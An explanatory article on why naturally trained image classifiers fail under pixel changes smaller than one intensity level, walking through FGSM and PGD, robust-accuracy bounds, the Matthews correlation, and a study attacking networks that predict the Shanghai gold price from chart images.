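# Why naturally trained image models fail under pixel changes smaller than one intensity level

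## What is a change smaller than one intensity level, and how is the damage measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "ostrich" or "the price will rise tomorrow". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Even when a network is very accurate on new pictures, anyone who has its weights can compute a faint change to a picture, often one a person can't notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

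Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) began this line of research on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they searched for the smallest change that would push a picture into a chosen wrong class. They succeeded on every sample and every network they tried. Random noise is far less effective. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier was still right about half the time. Computed changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a one-line formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

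*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) applies that formula and a stronger variant of it to networks that use charts of the Shanghai gold price to predict whether it will rise the next day. When no pixel changed by more than a quarter of one intensity level, some of the networks went from slightly better than chance to wrong on almost every case.

### Intensity levels and budgets

An 8-bit greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so there are 256 intensity levels. Before the image reaches a network, the loading software usually divides every value by 255, so 0 stays 0, 128 becomes about 0.502, and 255 becomes 1. One intensity level is a step of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Ma's charts go through this conversion. Each chart is 256 by 256 pixels, so the network receives 65,536 numbers between 0 and 1.

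An attack's budget, ε, is the most it may change any single pixel. Writing ε as a fraction of 255 shows the number of intensity levels directly.

| Budget | On the 0-to-1 scale | In intensity levels | Range open to a pixel stored as 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 0.00098 | one quarter | 127.75 to 128.25 |
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | one | 127 to 129 |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | eight | 120 to 136 |

Ma tested changes of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 level in the main experiments. Most work on photographs uses far larger budgets. The best-known contest on RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist attack, uses a budget of 8/255, which is 8 levels, or 32 times Ma's smallest. The contest uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still tests at 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*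 (2021) argues that this budget is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out nearly all the pictures that RobustBench's standard attack alters at 8/255.

A quarter-level change is also too small for an 8-bit image file to store. The file cannot hold a value such as 128.25, so the change exists only in the numbers the network receives after loading, and saving the picture again would round it away. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, because 8-bit images discard everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not give different answers to two inputs that differ by less than that at every pixel. They restricted the claim to problems with well-separated classes, which matters for gold charts because tomorrow's rises and falls are not well separated. Still, a chart model that reverses its answer over a quarter of a level is responding to a difference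 that its own image files cannot record.

Papers state the same budget in different units. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, keep pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so their ε of 16 means 16 levels. They stopped at 16 in most experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Other pipelines rescale the pixels a second time by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, so the budget must also be divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.25/255 in the picture becomes 1/255 in the network's input. Ma always defines the budget on the 0-to-1 scale and converts it where a network uses rescaled inputs, so a quarter of a level means the same change to the picture throughout.

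The budget limits what mathematicians call the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. If δ is the list of changes to all the pixels, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| ,$$

the size of the largest single change. Suppose an attack moves three pixels by +0.25, −0.25 and +0.1 levels. The norm is 0.25 levels, and it would still be 0.25 levels if the attack moved all 65,536 pixels of a chart by that much. So the norm caps how far each pixel moves and puts no limit on how many pixels move. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, and by that measure the all-over change is 256 times as large as the same change to one pixel. A budget in one norm therefore tells a reader little about a budget in the other.

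### Natural training and the attack on it

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. A network that gives the true label a probability of 0.54 has a loss of 0.62 on that example, and one that gives it 0.10 has a loss of 2.30. In natural training, also called standard training, the software adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small on unaltered examples x with labels y:

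$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

This objective does not refer to the neighbours of x. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls training with this objective "natural", in contrast with adversarial training, which feeds the network examples already perturbed to raise its loss.

An attack turns the procedure round. The weights now stay fixed and the picture changes, in whatever way makes the loss largest within the budget:

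$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

This attack, which Ma ran, is white-box, meaning that whoever runs it has the complete network and can calculate how the loss depends on every pixel. It is also untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which steered each photograph towards the class the network rated least likely. When the only possible answers are "rise" and "fall", the two kinds of attack are the same, because the only wrong answer is the opposite one. Ma presents the attack as a stress test of the images and networks, and does not claim that someone in the gold market could carry it out.

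### FGSM and PGD on three pixels

To find the worst δ, we use the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL. It lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. A negative entry means darkening the pixel raises the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

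FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction. It can ignore the sizes of the entries because the norm caps each pixel separately, so moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, pushing every pixel to its limit would do the most damage. For logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier, FGSM gives the most damaging change possible. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient can change as the pixels move.

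Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with that by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest value within ε of its original. Implementations also clip each pixel to the range from black to white. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure as the "basic iterative method", and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test under its present name.

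This example applies Ma's version of PGD to a three-pixel picture, with a budget of a quarter of an intensity level. The attack takes ten steps, each one tenth of the budget. The gradients are invented, and the pixel values are in intensity levels.

| | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 40 | 128 | 255 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.60 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
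| After FGSM | 40.25 | 127.75 | 255 |
| After the first PGD step | 40.025 | 127.975 | 255 |

The middle pixel moves as far as the left one, although its gradient is thirty times weaker. The right pixel would go above 255, so clipping returns it to white. FGSM stops here, leaving the middle pixel at 127.75. PGD computes a new gradient at the new values, and if the middle entry is now positive, the second step moves that pixel back up to 128.

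With Ma's settings, the projection never changes anything, because ten steps of a tenth of the budget each cannot exceed it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8. A pixel that starts at 128 and is pushed up at every step then reaches 136 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there for the remaining three.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

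Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack they ran. This share can be higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower, because a better attack might still find a perturbation that changes the answer on an image where theirs failed.

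*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses robust accuracy in terms of distances. Let δ* be the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image x. The true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which ‖δ*‖ is greater than ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for this smallest perturbation and returns a distance d(x). Because d(x) is the size of a perturbation that does cause an error, it can never be less than ‖δ*‖. Using d(x) in place of ‖δ*‖ can therefore overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it.

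The measured drop in accuracy depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist perturbations of up to 8 levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later reduced the accuracy of a network from the same work to 44.04%. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. For all but one of the 49 published defences they tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

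Testing with a single attack can be badly misleading. One of those models kept 89.48% accuracy under a version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy, but 0.00% under a version that maximises a different loss. Croce and Hein trace this kind of failure to the network's high confidence. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor (p − 1), where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. When p is almost exactly 1, the whole gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the pixels unchanged and the network looks robust.

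Occasionally researchers can also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network for handwritten digits, trained to make such proofs possible, is guaranteed to classify at least 93.32% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 76 levels). Under AutoAttack, it still classified 93.96% correctly. Its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers, which is about as precise as this kind of measurement gets. Most networks have no such guarantee, and other attacks can find failures that AutoAttack misses. AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but the attack combinations of Scionis and colleagues matched or beat it on 10 of 13 defences under the ℓ∞ norm.

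Ma's PGD has a fixed step size and maximises the cross-entropy, the two features that Croce and Hein blame for PGD's failures. It also starts from the clean image every time, whereas Mądry and colleagues started from a random point nearby. Where Ma found that accuracy collapsed, the finding stands, since a stronger attack could only make the collapse worse. But some of Ma's networks lose little accuracy at a quarter of a level, and those results deserve more caution because a stronger attack might do more damage.

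Robust accuracy at a single budget also leaves out a lot. Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all ten of the models they ranked moved by at least two places. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against summarising the curve by the area beneath it, because that area depends on where the curve starts and so cannot fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ. This makes it hard to compare a gold-chart model that starts barely above chance with a photograph model that starts above 90%. Robust accuracy is also an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a statement like "90% robust accuracy at 4/255" gives no information about the images that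 are easiest to attack, some of which may fail at a much smaller budget.

### Accuracy stops at zero, and a correlation does not

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers. It cannot be negative, and a model that gets everything wrong scores 0%. Ma's main score is a different one, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the predicted labels go along with the true ones. Call a rise "positive" and a fall "negative". TP and TN are then the numbers of rises and falls that the model predicts correctly, FP is the number of falls that it calls rises, and FN the number of rises that it calls falls:

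$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TN \times TP - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{(TN+FN)\,(FP+TN)\,(FN+TP)\,(FP+TP)}} .$$

The numerator is a product of successes minus a product of errors, so it is negative when the product of errors is larger. The score runs from 1 (everything right) through 0 (no better than chance) to −1 (everything wrong).

Ma's main test set has 279 days. Take an imaginary one with 280, of which 140 are rises and 140 are falls, and a model that gets 76 right and 64 wrong in each class. Its accuracy is 152/280, or 54.3%. Each bracket under the root equals 140, so the bottom line is 140² = 19,600, and

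$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{76^2 - 64^2}{140^2} = \frac{5776 - 4096}{19600} \approx 0.086 .$$

That is about the level of Ma's networks before any attack. If an attack makes the model wrong on all 280 days, the numerator becomes 0 − 140², the MCC is −1, and the accuracy is 0%.

In a case like this, with equal classes and equal errors in both, the two scores carry the same information. Let each class have N cases, with c of them right. Then

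$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{c^2 - (N-c)^2}{N^2} = \frac{2c}{N} - 1 ,$$

and since c/N is the accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{MCC}}{2} .$$

The conversion is only approximate when the model makes more errors on one class than the other. Suppose it gets 130 of the 140 rises right but only 22 of the 140 falls. It still has 152 right answers and 54.3% accuracy, but the MCC is now 0.135. The conversion is exact at an MCC of −1, which means 0% accuracy whatever the mix of classes.

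The formula also shows that a fall to −1 represents far more damage than a fall to zero. For the imaginary model, a drop from 0.086 to 0 means going from 152 right answers to 140, a net loss of twelve, while a drop to −1 means losing all 152. A model this close to chance has very little skill to lose, so a small drop in MCC near zero could come from a handful of days, but a score close to −1 requires almost every answer to be wrong.

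On clean charts, the network is right slightly more than half the time, so a negative score under attack does not mean that it has learned the market backwards. The score is negative because the attack uses each day's true label, y, to push the prediction towards the other class. If the attack succeeds every time, every prediction is wrong, and because there are only two classes, reversing the predictions would recover every label. This would reveal nothing new, since the attacker needed those labels to run the attack.

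## What happened to models that read financial charts?

Ma mainly asked whether a network predicts the gold price better from two pictures of the same data than from one. Ma also attacked the networks to compare their designs, and some failed completely.

### The pictures and the days

The data are daily prices and volumes for spot gold on the Shanghai Gold Exchange from 2005 to 2025. For each trading day, Ma turned the latest 15 days of records into two images. One is a 256-by-256-pixel chart of each day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the amount traded. The other is a 15-by-15 matrix of technical indicators, such as moving averages, which traders calculate from past prices and volumes. Ma enlarged the matrix to 256 by 256 pixels, so each of its 225 values covers about 290 pixels. The label is the direction of the next day's price move.

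That label is close to arbitrary on quiet days, when a 0.01% gain counts as a rise and a 0.01% loss as a fall. Ma therefore removed cases in which the next day's move was smaller than a threshold, and tried six thresholds from 0 to 1%. The average clean Matthews correlation (MCC) across all the neural networks was −0.002 with no filter, 0.082 at a threshold of 0.6% and 0.092 at 0.8%. It fell to 0.030 at 1%, where few cases were left. The main attacks use the 0.6% threshold, which keeps 1,989 of the 4,842 cases.

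Nobody could apply this filter in practice, because it depends on the size of a move that hasn't happened yet. Ma acknowledges this and treats the filtered days as an offline benchmark. The attacked networks predicted whether gold would rise or fall the next day, given that it would move by at least 0.6%, which is easier than the prediction a trader has to make. On the full set of days, most of the networks had no measurable skill that an attack could remove.

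Consecutive 15-day windows also overlap by 14 days before filtering, so a random split would put near-copies of the test charts into the training set. Ma instead split the cases by date, using the earliest for training, the next for validation and the latest for testing, with gaps between the three periods. At the 0.6% threshold, this gives 1,380 training cases, 240 validation cases and 279 test cases.

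### The networks

Ma used two kinds of network, both trained naturally. The smaller one, adapted from earlier work on gold forecasting, has a few convolution layers, which respond to local patterns in a picture, followed by a compact classifier. The larger one is ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. It was first trained on ImageNet photographs, and Ma trained it further on the gold pictures.

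Each kind of network can take one picture or both, and there are two ways of combining them. Early fusion stacks the pictures as two channels of a single image, much as a colour photograph stacks its red, green and blue. Late fusion gives each picture its own branch of the network and joins the two sets of features shortly before the final prediction. For late fusion, Ma also tried a training loss with an extra term:

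$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(z_f, y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{cons}}(z_a, z_b).$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, computed from the joint output $z_f$ and the true label $y$. The second part is large when the two branches' separate outputs, $z_a$ and $z_b$, disagree, and λ sets its weight. The attack results below use λ = 1, which Ma found slightly more robust than 0.5, though with a slightly lower clean score.

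Ma trained each network eight times from different random seeds and averaged the scores.

### Clean scores close to chance

At the 0.6% threshold, the small network had a clean MCC of 0.109 on price charts and 0.079 on indicators. Early fusion gave 0.089, and the best late-fusion version reached 0.130. ResNet-18 scored 0.082 on indicators but only 0.019 on price charts. If rises and falls are about equally common, an MCC of 0.109 means about 55% accuracy.

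These networks may have no skill. Random guessing on n cases gives an MCC that varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 279 cases. Their score of 0.109 is less than two standard deviations above zero. Averaging over eight seeds reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in the choice of test days, because all eight networks were tested on the same 279 days. Ma also chose the 0.6% threshold after comparing clean scores across thresholds, which tends to inflate the score at the chosen threshold.

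Logistic regression, a much simpler model, scored 0.116 on the raw pixels of the price charts at the 0.8% threshold, slightly above both neural networks on the same pictures. On the two pictures together at the 0.6% threshold, it scored −0.039. Swings of this size would be expected from models with little or no real signal.

The drops under attack are more reliable than the clean scores because they come from the same networks on the same days, before and after the pixel change. A lucky or unlucky set of days therefore affects both sides of the comparison.

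### A quarter of a level

The table gives the mean MCC under projected gradient descent (PGD) at the 0.6% threshold.

| Network | Pictures it receives | Picture attacked | Clean MCC | MCC at 0.25/255 | MCC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Price chart | Price chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small | Indicators | Indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| Small, early fusion | Both | Both | 0.089 | −0.014 | −0.317 |
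| Small, late fusion | Both | Price chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small, late fusion | Both | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Small, late fusion | Both | Both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18 | Price chart | Price chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet-18 | Indicators | Indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | Both | Price chart | 0.095 | −0.211 | −0.774 |
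| ResNet-18, late fusion | Both | Indicators | 0.095 | −0.959 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | Both | Both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

ResNet-18 had the most extreme result, on indicators. Its eight trained copies gave 8 × 279 = 2,232 answers, and their average MCC of −0.999 allows for about one correct answer in total.

Pixel changes of a quarter of an intensity level halved the small network's MCC on price charts, but the network did not collapse. Its MCC was already close to zero, so a few changed answers were enough to halve it. If rises and falls are about equally common, converting MCC to accuracy shows how many answers the attack reversed.

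| Network and picture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.25/255 | Accuracy at 1/255 | Right answers lost at 0.25/255 | Right answers lost at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, price chart | 55.5% | 52.7% | 45.6% | 5% | 18% |
| Small, indicators | 54.0% | 51.2% | 40.7% | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, price chart | 51.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% | 45% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, indicators | 54.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | over 99% | 100% |

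On price charts, the quarter-level attack changed the small network's answer on about eight of 279 days. The claim that a naturally trained model can lose all its accuracy to a change smaller than one intensity level holds here for ResNet-18 but not for the small network.

On indicators, the two networks had almost equal clean scores, 0.079 and 0.082, which gave no sign of how far apart they would be under a perturbation of a quarter of an intensity level, where they scored 0.024 and −0.999. The networks differ in depth, size and pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters.

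Ma repeated the attacks at the 0.8% threshold, with newly trained networks and 181 test cases. ResNet-18's MCC on indicators fell from 0.108 to −1.000 at a quarter of a level. The small network's MCC on price charts fell from 0.091 to 0.042 and then, at a full level, to −0.101. The repeat is most useful for ResNet-18 on price charts, because that network was at chance before the attack at the 0.6% threshold. At 0.8% its clean MCC was 0.109, among the best in the study, and it still fell to −0.489 and then −0.977, which suggests that the earlier collapse was not simply due to the network having learned nothing. The repeat isn't an independent replication, since every day in the 0.8% set also belongs to the 0.6% set.

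A further test doubled the largest budget to 2/255, eight times the budget at which ResNet-18 failed. At the 0.8% threshold, the small network still got roughly 36% of its answers right on price charts and 30% on indicators (scores of −0.279 and −0.410). Its performance therefore gets steadily worse as the budget grows.

### Does a second picture help?

With late fusion, attacking only one of the two pictures often did less damage. The clearest case is the small network, which kept an MCC of 0.084 when its indicator picture was attacked at one intensity level and 0.048 at two. Ma attributes this to the untouched price chart, which still provides evidence when an attack corrupts the indicators.

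That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the network relied little on the indicators. With pixel changes of one full intensity level, attacking the indicators lowered this network's MCC by 0.037, attacking the price chart lowered it by 0.150, and attacking both lowered it by 0.192. The two separate losses add up to nearly the joint loss, and most of it comes from the price chart. Testing whether the network's clean score drops when it is given the wrong day's indicators would help decide between the two explanations, but Ma does not report such a test.

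Ma measured how well each branch predicts on its own and found an MCC near zero for both, even though the joint output scored 0.121. Ma takes this to mean that the predictive signal lies in the combined features. I'd put less weight on this result, because the training loss compares the branch outputs only with each other, never with the true labels, so there was no reason to expect either branch to predict well alone.

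Having a second picture gave ResNet-18 hardly any protection. When the attack changed only the indicators, the MCC fell to −0.959 at a quarter of a level even though the price chart was intact, so the indicators could override the chart. When the attack changed only the price chart, late fusion helped somewhat, with a score of −0.211 against −0.443 for the version without indicators.

### The attack knew tomorrow's price

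PGD uses the true label, which here is tomorrow's price move. A real attacker would not know that move, so the scores near −1 do not measure what one could achieve.

Suppose an attacker can reverse any prediction of ResNet-18 on indicators but knows nothing about tomorrow. The most thorough thing to do is to reverse them all. Every correctly predicted rise becomes a missed rise, every correctly predicted fall becomes a false alarm, and the errors become right answers in the same way. The numerator of the MCC changes sign and the denominator stays the same, so

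$$\mathrm{MCC}_{\text{reversed}} = -\,\mathrm{MCC}_{\text{clean}} = -0.082 .$$

Accuracy falls from about 54% to about 46%. To reach −1, the attacker has to reverse only the 54% of answers that were right, which requires knowing tomorrow's price.

An attacker with some skill at forecasting could do better than this by making the model predict the opposite of their own forecast each time. The model's MCC would then be the negative of the attacker's. A score of −1 therefore requires a perfect forecast of the gold price, and anyone who had one could make more money by trading on it than by tampering with charts.

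The issue hardly arises for photographs. If a two-class model is right 95% of the time, reversing every answer lowers its accuracy to 5%, so knowing the labels can lower it by only five more points. The gold models start so near chance that nearly all of their fall below zero depends on knowing the labels.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares definitions of a successful attack. Some researchers count an attack as successful if the model's prediction changes. Others require the new prediction to differ from the true label. The two definitions agree if the model was right to begin with and the small change leaves the true answer as it was. Ma's models meet the second condition, because altering a chart's pixels doesn't alter tomorrow's gold price, but they fail the first on nearly half of the days, when their original prediction is wrong.

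The −0.999 for ResNet-18 is therefore evidence about only the roughly 54% of days that the network got right. On the other days, the attack pushed an already wrong answer further in the wrong direction, so the result doesn't show whether a quarter of a level could have reversed it. Ma did not run an attack in the opposite direction on those days, but I expect a change that small could have reversed the answer, because a network this close to chance has no obvious reason to be more stable on the days it gets wrong.

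It would be easy to run. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, faced the same problem, because an attacker can't know the future values that a forecasting model is trying to predict. They used the model's own forecast in place of those values and looked for a change that would move the output away from it. They then made the attack more specific by pushing the output towards random noise. Using a chart model's own predictions in the same way would show how many of them an attacker can change without knowing the future.

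Earlier work had found this problem in trading models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that look at one minute of a stock's order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell) and predict whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. One of their networks was right 36.6% of the time on Ford shares, compared with 33.3% for guessing, which put it about as close to chance as Ma's. Adding orders that amounted on average to 0.4% of the shares on the book reduced its accuracy to 7.2%.

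Goldblum and colleagues say that this attack requires the attacker "to know the future" and poses no real security threat. They then built one that uses only past data to compute a single fixed pattern of orders, which pushes the model towards a chosen prediction whatever the market does. A pattern computed on one kind of network produced the chosen prediction in 36% of eligible, correctly classified cases on that same kind of network, and in 40% on a recurrent network of a different design. Those rates are far lower than the first attack's, but they still represent serious control for an attacker who can't see ten seconds ahead.

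In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) used the same approach on models that predict the direction of share prices from minute-by-minute data. They computed one fixed change from 120 past samples, with equal numbers of rises and falls, and added it to later, unseen data. They measured success by how often the model gave the attacker's chosen prediction, whether or not that prediction turned out to be correct. This suits a forecasting model better than accuracy under an attack that knows the outcome, because it measures the attacker's control over the prediction regardless of what the market does.

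Ma's result still matters because pixel changes of a quarter of an intensity level reversed almost every correct answer that ResNet-18 gave on indicators. The attack needed the labels only to decide which answers to reverse. The share of reversed answers is therefore more informative than the −1, which mostly reflects the choices of an attacker who already knows the outcomes.

### Confident and wrong

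Ma also recorded the confidence of the late-fusion networks, which is the probability each network gives to its predicted answer. On clean test days, it averaged about 0.91 for the small network and 0.80 for ResNet-18, but their accuracies, converted from the MCC, were only about 56% and 55%. If the small network had been as accurate as its confidence implied, it would have been right on about 254 of the 279 days instead of about 156.

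A trader therefore can't take a model's high confidence as a sign that its answer is correct or stable. ResNet-18 gave its top answer an average probability of 0.80, but pixel changes of a quarter of an intensity level were enough to reverse nearly all its correct answers.

The small late-fusion network probably does resist these changes better than ResNet-18, rather than only appearing to because PGD stalled. An average confidence of 0.91 is far below the level at which the gradient rounds to zero and stalls the attack. The average could still hide some extreme cases, and Ma doesn't report confidence figures for the networks that take only one picture as input.

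### How far the results reach

With Ma's short PGD steps, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps push it the same way. If nine push it up and one pushes it down, it ends at 80% of the budget. Ma tried random starts at 2/255 in the stress test of the small late-fusion networks, and the scores were no worse. That suggests the loss is nearly linear over this range, in which case the ten steps all point the same way and the short steps barely weaken the attack. We don't know whether this holds for the other networks and budgets.

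There is also no control with random noise, so we can't tell how much of each drop comes from the careful choice of the change and how much from changing the picture at all. Random noise could not have produced ResNet-18's MCC of −0.999, though, because it carries no information about tomorrow's price and at worst would scramble the predictions, leaving an MCC near zero. But a little scrambling could well have lowered the small network's MCC from 0.109 to 0.054.

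Other studies of forecasting models did include random changes as a control. Goldblum and colleagues placed random orders with a budget of over $2 million, far more than their attack used, and the Ford network lost 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 29.3 under the attack. Liu and colleagues found a narrower gap in one test, on readings from electricity transformers. The squared error of a forecaster built on GPT-4 rose from 0.071 to 0.076 with random noise and to 0.083 with an attack of the same size. The gap varies so much between models that it would be unwise to assume one for the gold charts.

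All the results come from one market, one pair of picture designs and one test period at the end of the series. Ma notes that a different chart style or encoding of the indicators might change which networks fail. Ma also suggests that the networks rely on brittle features of the pictures, but no experiment tests this or any other mechanism.

Ma also did not train any network on perturbed charts, so the study doesn't show how much of the weakness such training would remove or how it would affect a clean score of 0.1. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020) had already tried this method, called adversarial training, on financial pictures. Its network classifies candlestick data, which are the open, high, low and close prices that traders draw as small bars.

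## Do models of photographs and other specialised images fail at budgets this small?

Many models of photographs fail at budgets this small. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, attacked two standard ImageNet networks with a budget of about a tenth of an intensity level and got wrong answers on roughly half the photographs. That budget is less than half the smallest one in the gold-chart study.

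Models of smaller images tolerate larger pixel changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network still classified more than half of its test images correctly under changes of one full intensity level. Their network for handwritten digits lost little accuracy under changes of seven levels.

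### The lowest bit of a photograph

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published an early result at this scale in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly, and reported that they could change its answer "to any desired label by only flipping the lowest bit of each pixel".

A stored pixel is an eight-digit binary number, and the lowest bit is its last digit. Flipping that bit turns 128 into 129 and 129 into 128, but it can't turn 128 into 127. The attack is therefore more restricted than one with a budget of one level, which can raise or lower each pixel.

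Their own table of average distances does not support so strong a claim.

| Attacker's goal | Mean ℓ∞ distance | In intensity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.004 | about 1 |
| A wrong label picked at random | 0.006 | about 1.5 |
| The least likely label | 0.01 | about 2.6 |

If reaching a randomly picked label takes 1.5 levels on average, flipping the lowest bit can't be enough to reach every label on every photograph. The table does support the narrower claim that a change of about one level is usually enough to produce some wrong label.

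The 0.004 figure may also overstate the network's robustness. Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous pixel values, then rounded every pixel to a whole level to produce a valid image. After rounding, any changed pixel differs from the original by at least one level, or 0.0039. If they measured the distances after rounding, 0.004 is about the lowest average they could have found, and a network that failed at a hundredth of a level would have had the same average. The two older attacks in the same table, FGSM and its iterative version, also average 0.004 when any wrong label counts as success.

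Saving a picture rounds away a change of a quarter of a level. When rounding spoiled an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repaired it every time by changing one pixel at a time between whole levels. A network that fails at a quarter of a level will therefore probably also fail on some picture that a file can store, with some pixels moved by a whole level and others unchanged.

### How to find the smallest change

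Researchers test changes smaller than one level by leaving pixel values unrounded and using a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

Croce and Hein's method starts from the margin, the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its output for the best wrong class. If the network were linear near the picture, the ℓ∞ distance to the point where wrong class *l* overtakes correct class *c* would be

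$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{f_c(x) - f_l(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_l(x)\|_1} .$$

The top line is the gap between the two outputs. The bottom line adds up, over all the pixels, how fast that gap changes as each pixel changes, ignoring signs. Suppose a picture has three pixels and a gap of 0.46, and changing each pixel by one level moves the gap by 0.60, 0.02 and 0.30 respectively. These add up to 0.92, so the distance is 0.46/0.92, or half a level. Moving all three pixels by half a level, each in the direction that shrinks the gap, brings the gap to zero.

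Real networks are not linear, so the attack repeats the calculation after each move. It estimates the distance to each wrong class and moves the picture to the nearest estimated boundary. Each move combines a step towards the boundary point nearest the current picture with one towards the point nearest the original, which keeps the search near the original. Whenever the network gives a wrong answer, the attack records the picture's distance from the original, moves the picture a tenth of the way back and continues.

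The attack by Pintor and colleagues adjusts its budget during the search. It shrinks the budget while the network's answer is wrong and enlarges it when the answer becomes right again. The adjustments get smaller, so the budget settles near the smallest one that makes the network answer wrongly.

Repeating an ordinary fixed-budget attack at different budgets can also estimate a photograph's distance. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) start at one level and halve the budget after each success or double it after each failure, until they have one budget that works and one that doesn't. They then search between the two. If the true distance is 0.3 levels, a perfect attack succeeds at 1 and 0.5, fails at 0.25, then succeeds at 0.375 and 0.3125 as the search narrows towards 0.3.

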